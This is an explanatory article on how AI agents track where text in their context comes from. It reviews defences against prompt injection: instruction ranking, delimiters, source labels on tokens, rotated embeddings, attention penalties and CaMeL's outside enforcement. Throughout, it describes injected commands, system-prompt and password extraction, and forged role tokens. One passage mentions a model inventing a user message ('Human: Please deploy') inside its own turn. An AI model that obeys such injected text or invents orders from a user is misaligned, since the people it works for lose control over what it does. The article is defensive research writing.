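An agent's own writing can come back to it labelled as a human message. When a conversation gets too long, deepagents, a toolkit from the company LangChain, has a model summarise it and continues from the summary. In *Prevent deepagents summary from rendering in client as human message*, a developer complained that the toolkit stores these summaries as human messages and offers no way to distinguish them from real ones. The developer only wanted to hide the summaries from users, but the model may also later mistake a wrong guess in a summary for something the user said, unless the text makes clear that it is a summary.

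Some developers now mark messages that look like the user's but aren't. LangChain's *SYSTEM MESSAGE PREFIX* describes a fixed opening for "human" messages that no human wrote, such as notices of a cancelled task, so that the software can leave them out of the displayed transcript. OpenClaw's *fix* for its open-source agent adds a field to messages from one agent session to another, so that readers of the transcript can tell them from a user's instructions. The model can probably read LangChain's opening too, since it is part of the message, but OpenClaw's field helps the model only if the harness also copies it into the context.

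There is little good public evidence of agents treating their own mistaken notes as fact. One Gemini user reported asking Gemini to compare two expensive pairs of earphones. A few days later, its answer to a question about coffee stated that the user owned one of the pairs. The user had never said so, but without a log we can't tell whether the error arose when Gemini saved the memory or when it read the memory back. Serval's experiment with the altered count is better evidence that a model will build on a false entry in its history. But that entry stayed in the same conversation under the assistant's tag, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would be more or less likely to rely on a saved note that returns as a tool result or a user message.

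## Can the source of text be built into the model or enforced around it?

A harness can usually identify the source of each passage when it assembles the context, even if the model later misidentifies it. Developers can try to preserve that information by training the model to respect role tags, marking the text more heavily, changing the network so that every token carries a label for its source, or having ordinary software check the model's actions. None of these methods can correct a wrong label. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that coding harnesses can relabel a tool's text as the user's or the system's when they rebuild the context, which gives the text more authority than a tool's output should have.

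### Training a model to rank its sources

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace and others, compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. Wallace's team trained GPT-3.5 on invented conflicts between instructions so that it would rank the system message above the user's message, and the user's message above tool output. A successor, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), uses five levels and accounts for the severity of each violation during training.

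Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give OpenAI's current rule in exact form. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions from role i, going down from system to developer, user and tool. The set of acceptable replies shrinks with each role:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some reply belongs to both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no reply can satisfy both, so the model disregards the user's request. If the user asks for a poem, the model can write one and still keep the PIN secret.

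A second model writes the lower-ranked message, tries it on the model being trained and revises it to make it more effective. A short program then grades the replies. This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its robustness against people who adapted their attacks to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. A score for user preference in ordinary conversation fell slightly, from 0.46 to 0.40.

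The ranking doesn't include the model's own messages, so it doesn't cover what to do when a tool result contradicts the model's earlier output.

A model can also resist attacks without learning to tell roles apart. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on that of Wallace's team. They then gave it a system message with a rule about which requests to refuse, and added an instruction to ignore the rule, either in the system message or in the user's message. A model that tracked roles should have given the instruction more weight in the system message. The fine-tuned model refused 99.2% of requests when the instruction was in the system message and 99.8% when it was in the user's message. Before fine-tuning, it refused 74% and 100%. The training seems to have taught the model to resist the words "Ignore the constraints" wherever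 they appeared, which made it less sensitive to roles.

Wang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on about 2,300 harmless examples, so that it could not learn to resist attacks by memorising them. In each example, the system message set a task, and the user's text could be read as either material for that task or a new instruction. For instance, the task might be to classify a question as factual, opinion or hypothetical, and the user's text might be "What if humans could live forever?" The trained model resisted many attacks. But its replies hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, so it had learned to decide what to obey by the kind of task rather than by which message it was in.

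Adding swapped examples to the training data reduced this problem, but the model now treated whatever came first as the instruction. On one type of attack, putting a little general text, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction cut the model's success rate from 100% to below 50%. Changing only the numbers that encode each token's position also weakened the instruction's effect. Ye and colleagues later found a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b, where text looked less like a system message the later it came.

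### Marking the text itself

A harness can put delimiters around untrusted text, enclose it in a random sequence that attackers can't guess, or add a reminder not to follow commands inside it. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, tested these measures on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On the SEP benchmark, injections succeeded 32.5% of the time with no defence, 30.9% with a reminder, 15.8% with a random sequence and 11.7% with delimiters. On mathematics tutoring material, however, the random sequence raised the injection success rate from 17.2% to 26.6%.

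Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, give two reasons why delimiters are weak. Only a few tokens carry the label, so its influence may fade over a long document, and attackers may find out what the delimiters are and use them. A harness could repeat the label throughout the document to keep its influence from fading. It could also use special tokens as delimiters, but Edelman and colleagues found that imitations of special tokens can still fool models.

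Wang and colleagues tried to strengthen the delimiters by training the vectors that represent them. This raised the rate at which the Llama model resisted attempts to extract its system message only from 33% to 35%. Leaving a gap in the position numbers between the system and user messages raised it to 62%. With a gap of 512, a system message that ends at position 7 is followed by a user message that starts at position 520, so the position of every token in the user's message gives some evidence of its role. The gap raised resistance to another attack only from 33% to 37%.

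### A label on every token

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that normally depends only on the token. Wu and colleagues add a second vector for the token's source, which can be the system, the user, outside data or the model's own output. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, the four source vectors add only 16,384 parameters. The method improved resistance to attacks by up to 15.75% on one benchmark and 18.68% on another. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) extends it with another learned vector for each source.

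Wu and colleagues gave the model's output its own label partly because a model's replies can contain instructions that matter later, such as a request for more details. But they trained and tested the model only on conversations with a single reply, so it never had to use the label to recognise one of its earlier turns.

Adding a vector may not keep the label clear. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the vectors of data tokens. It divides each vector into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). With either method, a simple classifier could separate instructions from data perfectly at the input of Llama 3.1 8B. In the later layers, the added vector gave little advantage over an ordinary model, while the rotation kept the two kinds of token easier to separate.

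Rotation lowered the average success rate of injections across six models from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The added vector made almost no difference on either. None of the models had been trained on attacks. When Zverev and colleagues left the injected words unrotated, as if they were instructions, a model followed them almost twice as often, so the rotation provided some of the protection. However, the method only distinguishes instructions from data and has no category for the model's own words.

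*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives each role its own stream of tokens. The streams are like columns in a table. The network reads the previous rows and fills in the next row of its output columns, so it can think or write while the user is still typing. Each stream has its own label vector and position numbers but can attend to the earlier rows of all the others.

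On one benchmark of injections hidden in data, separate streams cut the attack success rate from 76.0% to 42.2% for a Qwen2.5 model and from 80.7% to 41.9% for a Qwen3 model. They barely helped against attempts to extract a secret password, which still succeeded more than 95% of the time. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small and trained on little data. Their design gives the model's own words a separate column, but software can still prefill it.

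### Provenance-Aware Transformers

Zhang and colleagues combine source labels with a direct limit on attention. They call the result a Provenance-Aware Transformer, where provenance means the origin of the text. The harness assigns each token to one of four "rings", a term from operating-system security:

| Ring | Source | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operator's system message | Follow it |
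| 1 | The model's own earlier tokens | Build on them |
| 2 | The user, and outside content that the developer trusts | Use as requests and material |
| 3 | Untrusted outside content | Suppress it |

For token tᵢ in ring rᵢ, the input to the network is

xᵢ = E_tok[tᵢ] + α · E_org[rᵢ]

E_tok holds the usual token vectors, and E_org holds one learned vector per ring. α sets the strength of the label. It starts at 0.1 and changes during training because the token vectors can grow large enough to obscure the label.

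The limit works through attention. At each position, a transformer gives every earlier position a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and draws in information according to those weights. Zhang and colleagues add a term to the score that position i gives to position j:

aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d + B[rᵢ, rⱼ]

The first term is the usual measure of how relevant j is to i. The second comes from a table B, which has one entry for each pair of rings and is the same in every layer. Before the main security training, every entry is zero except the two that apply when the model's own tokens or the user's tokens attend to ring 3. Those two are set to a large negative number, −δ. The penalty covers the user's tokens because information from a web page could otherwise pass into the user's next message and from there into the reply.

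In an invented example, the model is choosing its next word and three earlier tokens compete for its attention. The weight of each is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of these values for all three. Let δ be 5:

| Earlier token | Score | Weight | Score with bias | Weight with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the user's question | 2 | 24% | 2 | 72% |
| From the model's earlier reply | 1 | 9% | 1 | 27% |
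| From a web page | 3 | 67% | −2 | 1% |

The web page's token was the most relevant, but the bias leaves it with almost no influence. An attacker can change the first term of the score by changing the wording, but can't change the ring.

The first stage of training uses 105,000 ordinary examples of conversation, general knowledge, mathematics and code, all with ring labels, to adapt the model to the new components. The second uses 60,200 more examples, of which 24,079 contain an injection that the model must ignore to answer correctly. Skipping the first stage left the resistance to attacks almost unchanged but made the answers much worse.

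The table shows how often injections succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Only SEP resembles the training data. The detector's figures are the share of injections it failed to flag.

| Defence | SEP | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 21.3% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| Delimiters | 11.7% | 9.0% | 22.4% | 4.1% |
| A detector, also named DataSentinel | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
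| SecAlign, which trains the model to prefer safe replies | 2.0% | 0.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning without rings | 0.8% | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Provenance-Aware Transformer | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning without rings accounts for most of the improvement. Its 8.6% on DataSentinel would be only five successful attacks, since the reported percentages fit a set of 58. The rings made more difference in harder tests. With Mistral-7B, PI-Attack succeeded 17.8% of the time after fine-tuning alone and 0.03% with rings. When attackers had full access to the Llama model and optimised their text against it, one method succeeded 19.7% of the time without rings and 1.6% with them.

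The bias provides most of the protection against injections. When Zhang and colleagues set it to zero in the finished Llama model, injections succeeded 68% to 90% of the time, far more often than against the original model. Perhaps the bias hid injections so well during training that the model never learned to ignore them without it.

The way the training data was labelled seriously weakens these results. In the second stage of training, the researchers inserted each injection into a document and labelled only the injection as ring 3, leaving the surrounding text in ring 2. The label therefore marked exactly which words the model should ignore, and the comparison model without rings got no such help. A real harness has a record that a web page came from a stranger, but no record of which sentence on the page is an attack.

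### Using a document that the model barely reads

If the harness instead labels the whole museum page as ring 3, the bias suppresses the closing time along with any injected command. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, but their test of general usefulness doesn't measure this loss because the test consists of 805 open-ended, chatbot-style requests rather than questions about untrusted documents. On that test, a judge preferred the Llama model with rings to the original in 48.8% of comparisons, so the new components did little harm when there was nothing to suppress.

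Adjusting the strength of the bias doesn't solve the problem, because a bias that depends only on the source can't let facts through while keeping commands out. Suppose the web page in the example had 1,000 tokens, each with a score of 3. With δ at 5, the page would still receive 93% of the attention, because many small weights add up. With δ at 20, it would receive less than 0.001%, and the model could get almost no information from it.

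The developer could put trusted documents in ring 2, but that removes the protection if an attacker gets text into one of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding more rings, or suppressing sources of mixed trust only moderately and using a detector to find suspicious passages. Rotation, as in *ASIDE*, avoids the problem by marking the document as data while leaving the model free to attend to it, but the model then has to learn how to treat marked text.

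### What the impossibility result rules out

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that nothing inside an ordinary transformer, including better labels or training, can guarantee that it will resist every injection. They define a property called semantic-faithful control, which a model has if untrusted text influences refusals, tool calls and similar decisions only through the text's meaning, not its encoding. For example, adding a string of meaningless characters to a harmful request should not turn a refusal into compliance.

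Their argument begins with how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text using only the network's internal vectors. If both kinds are equally common, the best possible judge makes errors at the rate

P_error = ½ · (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how different the two sets of vectors are. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At 0.9, the best possible classifier is wrong 5% of the time. The two sets always overlap for single tokens at the input, because a word like "help" has the same vector in a system message and on a web page. In three vocabularies, 62% to 82% of the tokens found in system messages also appeared in users' messages.

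Pant and colleagues also argue that training can't guarantee that a model will make the same decision for every form of a request. A useful model has to attend to untrusted text when it decides what to do, so that text can affect the decision. The same request can also take endlessly many forms, and training can cover only some of them.

The result depends heavily on Pant and colleagues' assumption that the vectors for trusted and untrusted text still overlap in the network's later layers. As evidence, they measured the distance between internal states for system messages and for users' messages in Llama 3.1 8B. But a moderate distance doesn't show overlap, since two groups can lie close together without sharing a point. They also treat role markers as forgeable, which is true of plain-text delimiters but not of special tokens. Edelman and colleagues showed that a transformer could recover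 the labelled role from special tokens every time.

A model could also have this property without resisting injection. If it obeyed every command on every web page, whatever the encoding, it would satisfy the property perfectly. The argument about endless forms shows only that success in training doesn't prove success everywhere, not that every model must fail somewhere. It is still a useful warning that developers can't infer a guarantee from training and testing alone.

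Pant and colleagues exempt designs that enforce a separation. These include separate networks for trusted and untrusted text, masks that block all attention from one to the other, and outside software that controls which actions are allowed. They also count *ASIDE* as an early example of a label that attackers can't forge. But a reliable label doesn't guarantee good decisions. Models with rotated vectors still followed 28.1% of the injections on one benchmark, even though the rotation correctly marked every data token.

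### Enforcement outside the model

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, leaves the model unchanged and controls what it can do. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes it as using two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. The other reads untrusted text and extracts the values the plan needs. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools. It stores each value with a record of where it came from and who may read it, and checks these records against the developer's rules before each call.

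Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the plumber's latest invoice. The plan is to find the invoice, extract the account number and amount, and make the payment. An instruction in the invoice to forward the user's email can't add a step, because the model that writes the plan never processes the invoice. If an attacker has changed the account number, the interpreter has still recorded that the number came from an email, so a rule could block payments to any account the user hasn't approved.

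This protection also hinders some legitimate tasks. A strict rule would block the plumber's real new account until the user confirmed it. And if a user says "do what the email from the landlord asks", the planning model can't write a complete plan without access to the email's contents.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the method works even with models whose internals are inaccessible. It warns that Python makes it hard to prove where information can flow, because variables can change type, errors can interrupt the normal order of execution, and programs can inspect themselves. It recommends using a language designed for security instead.

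Companies can also verify a model's own text outside the model, as Anthropic's servers do with the reasoning sent back to newer Claude models. This check is closer than any label discussed so far to the tags that brains attach when they produce a signal, and like those tags, it should reject even a perfect imitation. However, it covers only the reasoning, so the model can't use it to judge whether a sentence in a tool result deserves trust.

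Anthropic's ban on prefilled final turns is a narrower safeguard, since a harness can still invent whole earlier turns.

### What a label does for the model's own words

Most of these methods aim to stop outside text from gaining authority, and they do much less for the model's own earlier text:

| Approach | Injected text | The model's own text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's instruction ranking | Lowest rank | No rank |
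| Added source vector | Labelled as data | Labelled as output, tested only within one reply |
| Rotation | Rotated as data | No category |
| Separate streams | Kept in an input stream | Kept in an output stream, which software can prefill |
| Provenance-Aware Transformer | Little attention | Own ring, with no limit on attention |
| CaMeL | Can't add steps to the plan | Extracted values keep a record of their origin |
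| Checks on returned reasoning | No effect | Confirms that the reasoning came from the model |

Labeling the model's own tokens could help with the invented user messages in Claude Code. If the model writes "Human: Please deploy" in its own turn, a harness that labels tokens by who generated them would mark those words as the model's own (ring 1). The label on each word would then give a model trained to use it evidence that the user hadn't given the order. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, since their attacks all involve outside text.

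The same label could hide a claim's original source. If an agent reads a false closing time on a web page and repeats it in its reply, the new tokens belong to ring 1, and later steps can attend to them freely. CaMeL handles this better because when a model extracts a value from an email, CaMeL still records the email as the value's source.

A correct label also doesn't make an earlier claim true. If the agent guessed that the museum closes at six, ring 1 would show that the agent wrote "six", but not that it was guessing. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 3 12B kept firmly to answers presented as its own, so a clearer label might even make the error harder to correct.

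Developers could instead reduce the model's attention to its own earlier text, which might limit the spread of errors but would also make it harder for the model to follow its own plans or finish an argument. Recording the basis for each claim would be more useful for catching mistakes, because an agent could then tell a closing time it had read on the museum's website from one it had made up.
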